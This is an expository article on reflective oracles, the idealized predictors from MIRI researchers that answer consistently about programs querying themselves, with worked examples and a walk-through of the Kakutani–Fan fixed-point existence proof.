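# Reflective Oracles: Consistent Answers for Programs That Query Their Own Predictor

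## Why a program cannot compute its own predictor's answer

A reflective oracle is an idealized predictor of computer programs. Its answers stay correct even for programs that consult it and act on the result. Each question has the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

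Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley developed the idea in 2014 and 2015. They wanted a mathematical model of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The oracle is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics, and nobody proposes to build it. It isolates an old difficulty in the theory of computation. For any prediction method that a program can run, someone can write a program that runs the method and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

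### Programs that contain their own code

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in a 1936 paper. It consists of a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Its memory and running time are unlimited, so if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no real computer can either, however fast it is. An ordinary Turing machine is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing when given the same program and input. It may also run forever without producing an output.

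A program is text, so one program can take another's text as input. We can therefore look for a general predictor, a program P that reads the source code of any program and reports what that program will output. For simplicity, suppose the programs P reads take no input and output either 0 or 1.

A program can also work on its own source code. It cannot store a full copy of that code, since it would then have to be longer than itself, but it can rebuild the code if it is written in two parts. The second part is a set of instructions, and the first part stores the text of those instructions as data. When the instructions run, they use the stored text once in quotation marks, to rebuild the first part, and once as it stands, to rebuild the second. They can then do anything with the complete source code. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's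 code as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code. This result is now known as Kleene's second recursion theorem. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that the same technique yields two programs that each have access to the other's code.

For any candidate P, we can write a program D that rebuilds its own source code, runs P on it, and outputs 0 if P reports 1 and 1 if P reports 0. So P is either wrong about D or never finishes. This is true even if P only has to be right about programs that finish, because if P always finishes, so does D.

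Logicians call this style of argument diagonalization, after the diagonal of an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code. Each entry records what the row's program does when given the column's code. Flipping the entries on the diagonal, where each program is given its own code, produces a pattern of behavior that matches no row. Turing used the same argument to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program that claims to do this, one can write another that runs forever if the first program's verdict on it is "halts" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever."

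P might still be right about nearly every program that anyone cares about. It has to fail only where its report affects the behavior it describes, but this happens routinely when two capable players face each other in a game.

### Two players who simulate each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and that each starts with a description of the exact state of the universe, including the other's source code. Both machines are deterministic, so each will definitely play heads or definitely play tails, and each has all the information that determines the other's choice.

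Suppose each uses this information to predict the other correctly. If the first player chooses heads, the second foresees it and chooses tails. But the first foresees that as well and so chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that the first player chose heads. Starting with tails leads to a similar contradiction. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, one player has lost and would have won by switching, so no pair is possible if both players predict correctly.

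If the players try to predict each other by simulation, neither ever chooses, so no contradiction arises. The first player runs the second player's code, which begins by running the first player's code, which begins by running the second player's, and so on without end.

The endless loop and the contradiction are separate problems. If both players instead win when the pennies match, two heads and two tails are both consistent outcomes, but players that simulate each other still loop forever. Simulation causes that loop, and a better way of finding a consistent outcome might avoid it. Matching Pennies, however, has no consistent outcome as long as each player's choice is definite.

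The economist Ken Binmore explained what this meant for game theory in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined that the players are Turing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their complete programs) before play begins. A perfectly rational machine should then predict its opponents perfectly, since it knows every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, can do this, but it cannot, in Binmore's words, predict them "perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game." Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

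That conclusion also affects classical decision theory and game theory. Both assume a reasoner who may not know which of several possible worlds is real, but who can work out exactly what each available action would lead to in any given world. Real people and computers are known to fall short of this because they have limited time and memory. In Matching Pennies, the assumption fails even with unlimited time and memory.

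### Why a more powerful predictor does not help

One natural response is to give the players something stronger than a computer. An oracle is a black box that answers every question of a certain kind in a single step, and it need not be a program. A halting oracle answers whether a given Turing machine ever halts. A machine with access to one can predict any ordinary program. It queries the oracle about whether the program halts, then runs the program if the answer is yes and reports that it has no output if the answer is no. The machine can therefore predict D, which is an ordinary program.

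A halting oracle does not solve Matching Pennies, because both players now have the oracle, and its answers cover only machines without one. In a talk on their second paper, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor said, "Halting oracles can't talk about machines with halting oracles." A second, stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the first, but not about machines that use the second, and the same limit applies to every stronger oracle after it. A predictor in this hierarchy must be at a higher level than whatever it predicts, so two players cannot each predict the other.

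In the best-known theoretical models of learning, the predictor is one level more powerful than anything it predicts. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, considers every program that might be generating a sequence of data and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed, extends this idea to an agent that chooses actions for reward. Both consider only computable worlds but are not computable themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment, describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world around it. AIXI therefore has no accurate hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI.

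An oracle cannot correctly predict the output of every machine that can query that same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues considered the most permissive version of such an oracle in their talk. It must report 0 if a machine outputs 0 and 1 if it outputs 1, but it may report anything if the machine runs forever. Now suppose a machine asks the oracle for its own output and returns the opposite. This machine halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but whichever answer the oracle gives is wrong.

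This is the same construction as D, except that the predictor is an oracle instead of a program. The argument therefore shows that no correct answer exists, rather than showing a limit on what programs can compute. Making the predictor more powerful would not help.

### The half-and-half solution

A fixed point of a rule is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. The contrary machine outputs 1 − x when the oracle answers x, so a correct answer would have to be a fixed point, with x = 1 − x. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, but one half does, and it is the only solution between 0 and 1.

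Game theory has long used this solution. A player may choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better on average by changing only their own. Suppose the second player in Matching Pennies plays heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by playing heads and with probability 1 − q by playing tails. If q is above one half, the first player's best reply is always heads, but the second player does best against that by always playing tails, which makes q zero. If q is below one half, the same reasoning makes q one. Only q = ½ is stable, and by symmetry the first player must also play heads half the time. Knowing the other's strategy then gives neither player an advantage, because both actions win equally often.

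John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. It is a fixed point in the sense above because each player's strategy is already a best response to the others'. In *Topological truth predicates*, the forum post that started this line of work, Fallenstein (writing as Benya_Fallenstein, 2014) described mixed strategies as a rather general way to avoid diagonalization, but granted that Nash equilibrium may be a poor model of how real players behave.

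Adding coin flips to Turing machines does not solve the problem, because a player that has to compute its opponent's probabilities before settling its own still falls into endless simulation. Classical game theory avoids this by treating players as special objects. The theorist lists them, writes down their payoffs and finds the equilibrium from outside. In a world that runs on physical laws, nobody supplies that list, and a player is a physical object no more special than a rock or a cloud, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it.

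An oracle that reports exact probabilities instead of definite outputs also fails. A machine can ask for its own probability of outputting 1, output 1 if the reported number is one half or less, and output 0 otherwise. The true probability is then 1 if the report is one half or less and 0 if it is higher, so every possible report is wrong. The oracle's answers therefore have to be random themselves, because the machine can exploit a report that is always the same.

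Reflective oracles meet this requirement. The programs that use them are probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can also flip coins and send yes-or-no queries to an oracle whose answers may be random. Suppose the contrary machine queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 is then exactly the threshold in the query, the only value at which the oracle may give either answer. The oracle also determines the equilibrium, which a theorist would otherwise have to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, describes the oracle as selecting a single fixed point, known to all the players, for their beliefs about one another.

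### Where the idea came from

Fallenstein's post, dated 15 November 2014, used the language of set theory rather than Turing machines of this kind. It extended that language with a symbol for a function that takes two sentences and returns a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the two sentences cannot both be true and they meet a further technical condition, the function returns 0 when the first is true and 1 when the second is true. When neither is true, it may return any number in that range. The sentences may mention the function itself. An agent choosing between two actions could then use "the first action is strictly better" and "the second action is strictly better" as its pair of sentences, and the resulting number as the probability of choosing the second. If one action is better, the agent takes it. If they tie, any probability will do, and this freedom keeps the construction consistent.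 Fallenstein named mixed strategies and Christiano's earlier proposal of a reflection principle for probabilistic logic as the two main inspirations.

Christiano replied in the comments that few readers could follow the idea in this form, and sketched a version with oracles and probabilistic Turing machines. He had discussed it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. Fallenstein took up the suggestion in a second post. Taylor described the later steps in a March 2015 summary in *Forum Digest*, published under the name jessicata (2015). In Fallenstein's first Turing machine version, the oracle had to answer 0 about any program that might fail to halt under some oracle. A later version dropped that rule and left the answers about such programs partly unspecified, which made it much simpler to define a form of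 Solomonoff induction.

MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced two papers from this work. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano defined the oracle, proved that it exists, and showed that agents that use it to choose their actions play Nash equilibria. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used it to build variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that can consider worlds containing reasoners as powerful as themselves.

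Both papers address how a reasoner should predict a world that includes the reasoner itself, which jessicata called the naturalized induction problem. The summary described reflective oracles as progress on this problem but still listed it as open. In their July 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues noted that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems that predict other predictors will have to cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts, which the oracle removes by assumption.

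## What a reflective oracle is and how it answers

A query to a reflective oracle names a machine and a threshold. The machine, M, is a probabilistic oracle machine and may send queries of its own, including queries about itself. The threshold, p, is a rational number between 0 and 1, because a machine has to write out the whole query in finitely many symbols. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1, and let P(M = 1) be the probability that it outputs 1. An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such machine and every threshold:

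- If P(M = 1) > p, then O answers 1.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O answers 0.

When P(M = 1) equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues interpret 1 as meaning that the probability is at least p and 0 as meaning that it is at most p, so at equality either answer is true, even if chosen at random.

P(M = 1) itself depends on how the oracle answers. Changing one answer can change what many machines do, which can change the correct answers to other queries and to the original one. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, a set of answers that stays correct when every machine uses those answers. Showing that such a set exists requires a proof.

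The oracle uses fresh randomness for each call (Kusum, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, 2026). If a machine sends the same query twice, the two answers are independent, like two flips of one biased coin. To describe an oracle completely, it is therefore enough to list the probability that it answers 1 to each possible query. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that are part of the environment they predict, defines an oracle as such a list and does not require that any program can compute the list.

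When the oracle answers at random, each answer must be independent of the others, even if the query is the same. If the oracle flipped a coin once for each query and then repeated the result forever, it would be deterministic from then on, and the contrary machine of the previous section would make its answer wrong every time.

### Solving for the oracle's answer

The contrary machine M = 1 − O(M, ½) outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to a query about M at threshold ½. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, then 1 − x would be above the threshold, and the first condition would require x = 1. If x were above ½, then 1 − x would be below the threshold, and the second condition would require x = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability exactly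 ½.

A less extreme machine can also force the oracle to randomize. Suppose M sends the same query about itself, then outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the answer is 1. Then

P(M = 1) = 0.9(1 − x) + 0.2x = 0.9 − 0.7x.

If the oracle always answered 0, P(M = 1) would be 0.9 and the correct answer would be 1. If it always answered 1, P(M = 1) would be 0.2 and the correct answer would be 0. The oracle must therefore randomize, which it may do only if P(M = 1) is exactly ½. If it answers 1 with probability x, then P(M = 1) = 0.9 − 0.7x, which equals ½ when x = 4/7, or about 57%.

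The value x = 4/7 is the bias in the oracle's answers that brings M's probability of outputting 1 to the threshold of ½. So x is not an estimate of that probability, although both are ½ for the contrary machine. At any other threshold, the oracle gives a definite answer about M: for example, always 1 at 0.49 and always 0 at 0.51.

Some machines that query the oracle about themselves cause no difficulty. If the 0.2 in the example becomes 0.6, M outputs 1 with probability above ½ whichever answer it receives, so the oracle always answers 1 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.6. A machine whose output tends to match the oracle's answer instead of contradicting it can have several consistent answers.

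When a machine repeats a query, the oracle's answers are independent. Suppose M sends the query about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Then P(M = 1) = (1 − x)², which equals ½ when x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. If the second answer always matched the first, P(M = 1) would be 1 − x, and x would be ½. Fallenstein and colleagues use the general fact that if there is a limit on how many calls a machine makes, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities.

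### Finding a probability by binary search

The oracle answers each query with only one bit, but a caller can use repeated queries to find a probability to any accuracy. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The caller first queries at ½ and gets 0, so the probability is at most ½. It then queries at ¼, the middle of the remaining range, and gets 1. A query at ⅜ gives 0, which leaves the range from ¼ to ⅜. Each query halves the range, and after ten queries it is less than a thousandth wide.

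This search uses M's description but never runs M, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*. The oracle thus removes the endless loop that arises when two players simulate each other. Each player can find the other's probabilities in a fixed number of queries, even if the other is running the same kind of search at the same time.

The search still works if it queries at M's exact probability. If that probability is ½, the first answer may be random. If the answer is 1, the search continues in the upper half, where every later answer is 0 and the range narrows down toward ½. If the answer is 0, every later answer is 1 and the range narrows up toward ½. Two searches for the same probability may therefore return slightly different estimates, one just below ½ and one just above. This could mislead a program that asks for the same probability several times and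 expects consistent replies. Kusum has the program store each estimate and reuse it for repeated requests.

The search may never establish whether the probability is exactly ½. After twenty queries, the range might be less than a millionth wide with ½ at one end, and after forty it might be far narrower with ½ still at that end. The probability could be ½ or differ from it by less than the width of the range.

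No procedure can determine in every case whether the probability is exactly ½, but repeating the query at ½ sometimes does. If the caller ever gets both answers, the probability must be exactly ½, because at any other value the answer never varies. A long run of 1s is inconclusive. The probability may be above ½, or it may equal ½, where the oracle is free to answer 1 always or nearly always.

If a test always finished and correctly reported whether a machine's probability was above, below or equal to ½, the paradox would return. A machine could run the test on itself and make every verdict wrong, just as it could with an oracle that reports exact probabilities. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it gives every probability to any desired accuracy but does not always reveal whether a probability exactly equals a given value.

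A machine S can still attempt the test by searching for its own probability of outputting 1 until the range excludes ½. It then outputs 0 if the range lies above ½ and 1 if it lies below. If the oracle's answers put the probability above ½, the search would end and S would always output 0, contradicting those answers. If they put it below ½, S would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The answers must therefore put the probability at exactly ½, so the search never ends. But then S never outputs anything, and its actual probability of outputting 1 is zero. The two conditions above do not cover S because they apply only to machines that halt.

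### Machines that may never halt

Fallenstein and colleagues extended the definition by changing the second condition. The oracle must now answer 0 if the probability that M does anything other than output 0, including running forever, is below p. This is the same as before for a machine that always halts with a 0 or a 1, but for other machines it leaves a range of values of p where neither condition applies.

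Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.5. Somewhere in between, it has to switch. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, each machine has a single cutoff q, which satisfies

P(M = 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and may randomize at q itself, so a binary search for M's probability finds q. If q is 0.35, M appears to a caller to output 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 with probability 0.65. The oracle has assigned 0.05 of the missing 0.2 to 1 and the remaining 0.15 to 0. This full distribution is the completion of M.

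Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, explained this as pretending that every machine keeps producing output. When a real run stops producing bits, the oracle answers as if more bits followed, drawn from some arbitrary distribution. (In that post the meanings of the answers 0 and 1 are the reverse of those in the later papers.)

We can also use the completion to work out how the oracle answers queries about S, the machine that searches for its own probability. S never outputs anything, so the inequality would allow any cutoff from 0 to 1. But any cutoff other than ½ would make the search finish and produce a contradiction, so the oracle must place the cutoff at exactly ½. Self-reference therefore determines how the oracle fills in S's missing probability, but nothing determines this for a machine that loops forever without consulting the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues point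 out that the oracle may give such a machine any distribution, including one that no ordinary program can compute. It may also complete two machines with identical output probabilities differently, because it assigns completions to programs rather than to their output probabilities.

Because of this freedom, the oracle's answers need not reveal whether a machine halts. If the oracle sets an endlessly looping machine's cutoff to 1, it can give the same answers about that machine as about one that immediately outputs 1. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that no single procedure for deciding whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. Fallenstein had earlier pointed out that no oracle could decide this for machines with access to that same oracle, because Turing's halting argument applies to them too.

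In their July 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a procedure that turns any machine M into a machine N that halts with probability 1. N flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, N queries the oracle about M at threshold ½ and outputs the answer. If it lands tails, N makes the same query but uses the answer to move the threshold, to ¾ after a 1 and to ¼ after a 0, and then flips again. N repeats this, halving the range each time, and needs two flips on average.

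N outputs 1 with probability exactly q. It stops at the first flip with probability ½, at the second with ¼, at the third with ⅛, and so on, and outputs the oracle's answer at that stage, which is the corresponding binary digit of q. If the cutoff q is 0.3, the answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, and the total chance of outputting 1 is ¼ + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3. N is at least as likely as M to output 0, and at least as likely to output 1. The extra probability comes from the cases where M runs forever.

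*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts the arbitrary filling-in as a drawback. Solomonoff induction favors simple programs, but a version built on a reflective oracle also averages in the invented outputs of programs that never halt, which have nothing to do with simplicity. The paper offers an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the averaged prediction and does not fill in missing probability. With this oracle, each machine must limit in advance how many queries it makes for each bit of output, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future. The arbitrary filling-in is a fairly mild drawback for prediction, since the paper notes that the reflective version still converges to accurate predictions in any environment that keeps producing output.

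### The strict and looser definitions

The version with a single cutoff is called a step reflective oracle, because its answers drop from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold rises. Leike and colleagues used a looser definition in 2016, which keeps the two conditions but lets the chance of the answer 1 vary in any way in the gap between them. The table compares the two versions for the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever.

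| Threshold | Step version with cutoff 0.35 | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | always 1 | always 1 |
| 0.35 | may randomize | may randomize |
| 0.45 | always 0 | may randomize |
| 0.60 | always 0 | always 0 |

If a machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, the gap shrinks to a single point and the two definitions agree. Fallenstein and colleagues' 2015 conditions for machines that may not halt also allow the looser behavior, but the oracle they construct in their existence proof has a single cutoff for each machine.

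Under the looser definition, repeating a binary search about the same machine can give a different number each time. For example, suppose a machine loops forever and the oracle answers every query about it with a fair coin flip. Each answer then sends the search up or down at random, so the search is equally likely to converge to any number between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average over all possible results, which here is ½.

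A caller can still find this average reliably. Wyeth and colleagues describe a second machine that runs the random search and then outputs 1 with whatever probability the search finds, so its overall probability of outputting 1 is the average. Because this machine halts with probability 1, even a looser oracle has no gap within which its answers can vary, and a binary search using queries about the machine always converges to the average.

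Wyeth and colleagues say that the looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive approximations can approach it. They adopt the strict definition because the looser one is hard to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs.

### Longer outputs and larger alphabets

An oracle that answers queries about single bits is enough even for machines that output long strings. Fallenstein first defined an oracle that could be asked whether a machine's output starts with a given string. A follow-up post, *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, gives a simpler method. The machine takes the bits produced so far as input and outputs only the next one, and the query includes that input. To find the probability of the string 101, a caller finds the probability that the first bit is 1, the probability of a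 0 after 1, and the probability of a 1 after 10, then multiplies the three. Later papers use this form of query, which specifies a machine, an input and a threshold.

If each output is one of several symbols, such as the possible moves in a game, the query must also name a symbol, and the machine has a separate cutoff for each one. Wyeth and colleagues require each cutoff to be at least the probability that the machine outputs that symbol, and all the cutoffs to add up to 1. Without the second requirement, an oracle could give a looping machine with three possible symbols a cutoff of ½ for each, and the supposed probabilities would add up to 1.5. With only two symbols, the cutoff for one determines the cutoff for the other, so this problem does not arise.

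When machines model a player and its surroundings, the player should output actions and the surroundings should output observations. Wyeth and colleagues therefore sort the symbols into types and require the cutoffs to add up to 1 within each type. If a machine that should output an action outputs an observation instead, the oracle treats this as a failure to halt and redistributes the probability among the actions.

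## Why such an oracle exists: the fixed-point proof

The examples so far involved one machine and one unknown answer. A full oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about machines that may query one another in loops or endless chains. A contradiction could arise anywhere among these answers. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one consistent set of answers exists. They treated the answers as unknowns in an infinite system of conditions, then used a theorem from topology to show that the system has a solution.

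### Two tables of unknowns

The proof uses two infinite tables whose entries are numbers from 0 to 1. The first, *query*, has an entry query(M, p) for every machine M and threshold p, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The second, *eval*, has an entry eval(M) for every machine M. If M always halts with a 0 or a 1, eval(M) will turn out to be the probability that M outputs 1.

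Here a "machine" includes the current contents of its tapes, so a machine that has run for one step counts as a new machine with its own entry. This lets the proof relate M's entry to the entries of the machines M could become after one step, without running M to the end.

The proof defines which pairs of tables are acceptable updates of a given pair, whether or not the given pair is correct. The updated entry eval′(M) depends only on M's first step.

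| First step of M | Updated entry eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary deterministic step to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip, leading to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| A query (K, p), leading to N after the answer 0 and N′ after the answer 1 | (1 − x) · eval(N) + x · eval(N′), where x = query(K, p) |

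The updated entry query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and 0 if eval(M) is less than p. If eval(M) equals p, it may be any number from 0 to 1. A fixed point is a pair of tables that is an acceptable update of itself.

The contrary machine, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself at threshold ½, needs only a few of these entries. Let x be the oracle's probability of answering 1. After the answer 0 the machine halts with output 1, and after the answer 1 it halts with output 0, so the oracle-call rule gives

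eval(M) = (1 − x) · 1 + x · 0 = 1 − x.

Together with the query rule, this again leaves x = ½ as the only consistent answer.

The proof keeps a table of output probabilities alongside the oracle's answers because a machine's true output probability, worked out from those answers alone, can jump. Suppose a machine R repeats one query until it gets the answer 1, then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability x, however small, R is certain to output 1 eventually. If x is 0, R runs forever. Its true probability of outputting 1 therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as x rises above 0. The step-by-step rule instead gives eval′(R) = (1 − x) · eval(R) + x, which changes smoothly with x. When x is 0, the rule only requires R's entry to equal itself, so the entry could be any probability. The oracle's completion of machines that never halt comes from this freedom.

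### The jump at the threshold

The best-known fixed-point theorem, due to L. E. J. Brouwer, covers continuous functions, which have no jumps. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself fits inside a unit square. The graph starts on or above the square's rising diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the function's output equals its input.

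The rules for eval are continuous, but the rule for query is not, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passes the threshold. For the contrary machine, the two rules together send every x below ½ to 1 and every x above ½ to 0, so the graph jumps over the diagonal at x = ½ without touching it.

Choosing one standard answer for ties does not repair this, because the right probability differs from machine to machine. If the oracle always answered ties with a fair coin flip, the contrary machine would have a fixed point. But the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.9 − 0.7x has a consistent answer only if the oracle answers 1 with probability 4/7 at the tie, so a fair coin would leave it without one.

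Another option is to let the oracle be slightly imprecise. Suppose that within 0.01 of the threshold, its chance of answering 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability of outputting 1 rises. The rule is then continuous, and an extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinite tables gives a fixed point. For the machine just mentioned, at threshold ½, the oracle answers 1 with probability x = 0.41/0.72, or about 0.569, and the machine outputs 1 with probability about 0.501. Because 0.501 is above ½, an exact oracle would always answer 1, but this one randomizes. A narrower band makes the error smaller, and x approaches 4/7 as the width approaches zero, but no band of positive width gives an exact oracle.

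The proof gets exact answers by allowing every value at the tie. The contrary machine's graph then gains a vertical segment at x = ½, which joins its two halves and crosses the diagonal at height ½. The other machine's graph gains a segment at x = 4/7, which crosses the diagonal at height 4/7. The rule now gives more than one output at the tie, so it is a set-valued map, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to it.

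### The Kakutani–Fan theorem

Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps in 1941, and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's version to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. Fan's theorem, in the form the proof needs, concerns a map that assigns to each point of a compact, convex set a subset of that set. If every assigned subset is non-empty, convex and closed, and the map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own assigned subset. In this proof, each point is a pair of tables, and its assigned subset contains all the acceptable updates of that pair.

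A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging two pairs of tables entry by entry gives another pair with entries from 0 to 1, so the whole space is convex. The set of acceptable updates to a given pair is also convex, because the rules constrain each updated entry separately, either fixing it at a single number or letting it be anything from 0 to 1. This set is therefore a kind of infinite-dimensional box, which is never empty and is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

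The oracle must be random because the proof requires the set of permitted values to be convex. If the oracle had to give definite answers, the only permitted values at a tie would be 0 and 1. That set is not convex, and the contrary machine would have no fixed point.

Suppose a sequence of pairs of tables converges, and a sequence of acceptable updates, one for each pair, converges too. The graph is closed if the limit of the updates is always an acceptable update of the limit of the pairs. Each rule for eval is an equation that adds and multiplies a few entries, so it still holds in the limit. For query, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onward, so the updated answer is 1 from that point on, and its limit is 1. The case below p works the same way. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, the rule permits any answer, so there is nothing to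 check.

This last case shows why the oracle's answer must be unconstrained when the probability equals p. If the oracle had to answer 0 whenever the probability was at most p, a sequence of probabilities could approach p from above with a required answer of 1 at every stage but 0 at the limit.

Compactness is the least obvious condition, since the tables have infinitely many entries. Here it means that every sequence of tables has a subsequence that converges to some table. A sequence of tables converges when each entry converges, though different entries may do so at different rates.

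There are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, so we can number the table's entries. Since every entry lies between 0 and 1, any sequence of tables has a subsequence in which the first entry converges. That subsequence has a further subsequence in which the second entry also converges, and so on down the list. The first table of the first subsequence, the second table of the second, and so on form a sequence in which every entry converges. The space of tables is therefore compact, which also follows from Tychonoff's theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact.

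Convergence is defined entry by entry because some sequences of tables would have no convergent subsequence if tables counted as close only when all their entries were close at once. For example, take a sequence of tables that each have a single 1, further down the list each time, and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these tables differ by 1 in some entry, so no subsequence could converge under the stricter definition. Under the entry-by-entry definition, the sequence converges to the table of zeros.

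The original proof left a small step unstated. Fan's theorem uses upper semicontinuity, which the proof replaces with the condition about convergent sequences. Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on Fallenstein's multibit post that this replacement requires the space to have a suitable notion of distance. It has one because the list of entries is countable. For example, the distance between two tables can be the sum of the differences between their entries, weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

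Wyeth and colleagues adapted the proof to machines with more than two possible outputs, and most of the argument stays the same. Each machine's entry in eval becomes a list of probabilities, one per symbol, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is compact and convex. The average of two such lists also adds up to 1, so the coin-flip and oracle-call rules always produce a valid entry. When symbols have types, such as actions and observations, each entry contains a separate list for each type.

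*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same two-table argument for its alternative oracle, which answers questions about a single averaged prediction. At the fixed point, the oracle's answers must match a predictor that itself queries the oracle.

### From a fixed point to a reflective oracle

Fan's theorem guarantees a pair of tables that obeys all the rules, but not that these tables describe real machines. The rules relate each eval entry to other eval entries and, as R's entry shows, may not determine it completely. Fallenstein and colleagues use induction on running time to prove that the tables do describe real machines.

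Let the oracle answer 1 to each query with the probability given in the query table. The claim is that for every machine M and every number of steps T,

P(M outputs 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within T steps).

At T = 0, no machine has output anything yet, so this claim is only that eval(M) is between 0 and 1. Now suppose the claim holds for every machine at some T, and consider a machine M running for T + 1 steps. If M halts at once with a 0 or a 1, eval(M) equals that output. If M takes a deterministic step to N, it outputs 1 within T + 1 steps exactly when N outputs 1 within T steps, and eval(M) = eval(N).

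If M sends a query and receives the answer 1 with probability x, it continues as N′ with that probability and as N otherwise. Its chance of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps is therefore

(1 − x) · P(N outputs 1 within T steps) + x · P(N′ outputs 1 within T steps).

By the claim for T, this is at most (1 − x) · eval(N) + x · eval(N′), which is eval(M). Coin flips work the same way, and so does the upper bound. The claim therefore holds for every T, and letting T grow without limit gives

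P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

If P(M = 1) is above p, then eval(M) is above p, so the query rule makes the oracle answer 1. If P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, so the oracle answers 0. The oracle therefore meets the conditions for a reflective oracle, including the extended condition for machines that may never halt. Each machine M has a single cutoff, eval(M), so the proof yields a step reflective oracle.

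The induction also relies on the oracle using fresh randomness for each call. N's entry describes N as a machine that has just started, whose only record of earlier oracle calls is what is on its tapes. If the oracle repeated its earlier answers, N's later behavior could depend on a call that its tapes do not record, and the oracle-call rule would be wrong.

### Choosing which queries must have correct answers

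Fallenstein and colleagues proved a stronger result than the existence of a reflective oracle. For any oracle O, however inaccurate, and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that satisfies the reflective conditions for every query in R and gives the same answers as O to every other query. If R contains all queries, O′ is a reflective oracle.

The only change to the proof is that, for a query outside R, the updated entry must equal O's original answer probability. That probability is a constant, so the conditions of Fan's theorem still hold.

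Under the stronger result, correct answers outside R can become wrong. Suppose O always answers 1 about the contrary machine at threshold ½. A second machine, K, sends that same query and outputs the answer, so K always outputs 1, and O correctly answers 1 about K at threshold ¾. Now let R contain only the query about the contrary machine. The new oracle O′ answers that query with a fair coin flip, so K outputs 1 only half the time. The theorem requires O′ to keep O's answer of 1 about K at ¾, which is now wrong.

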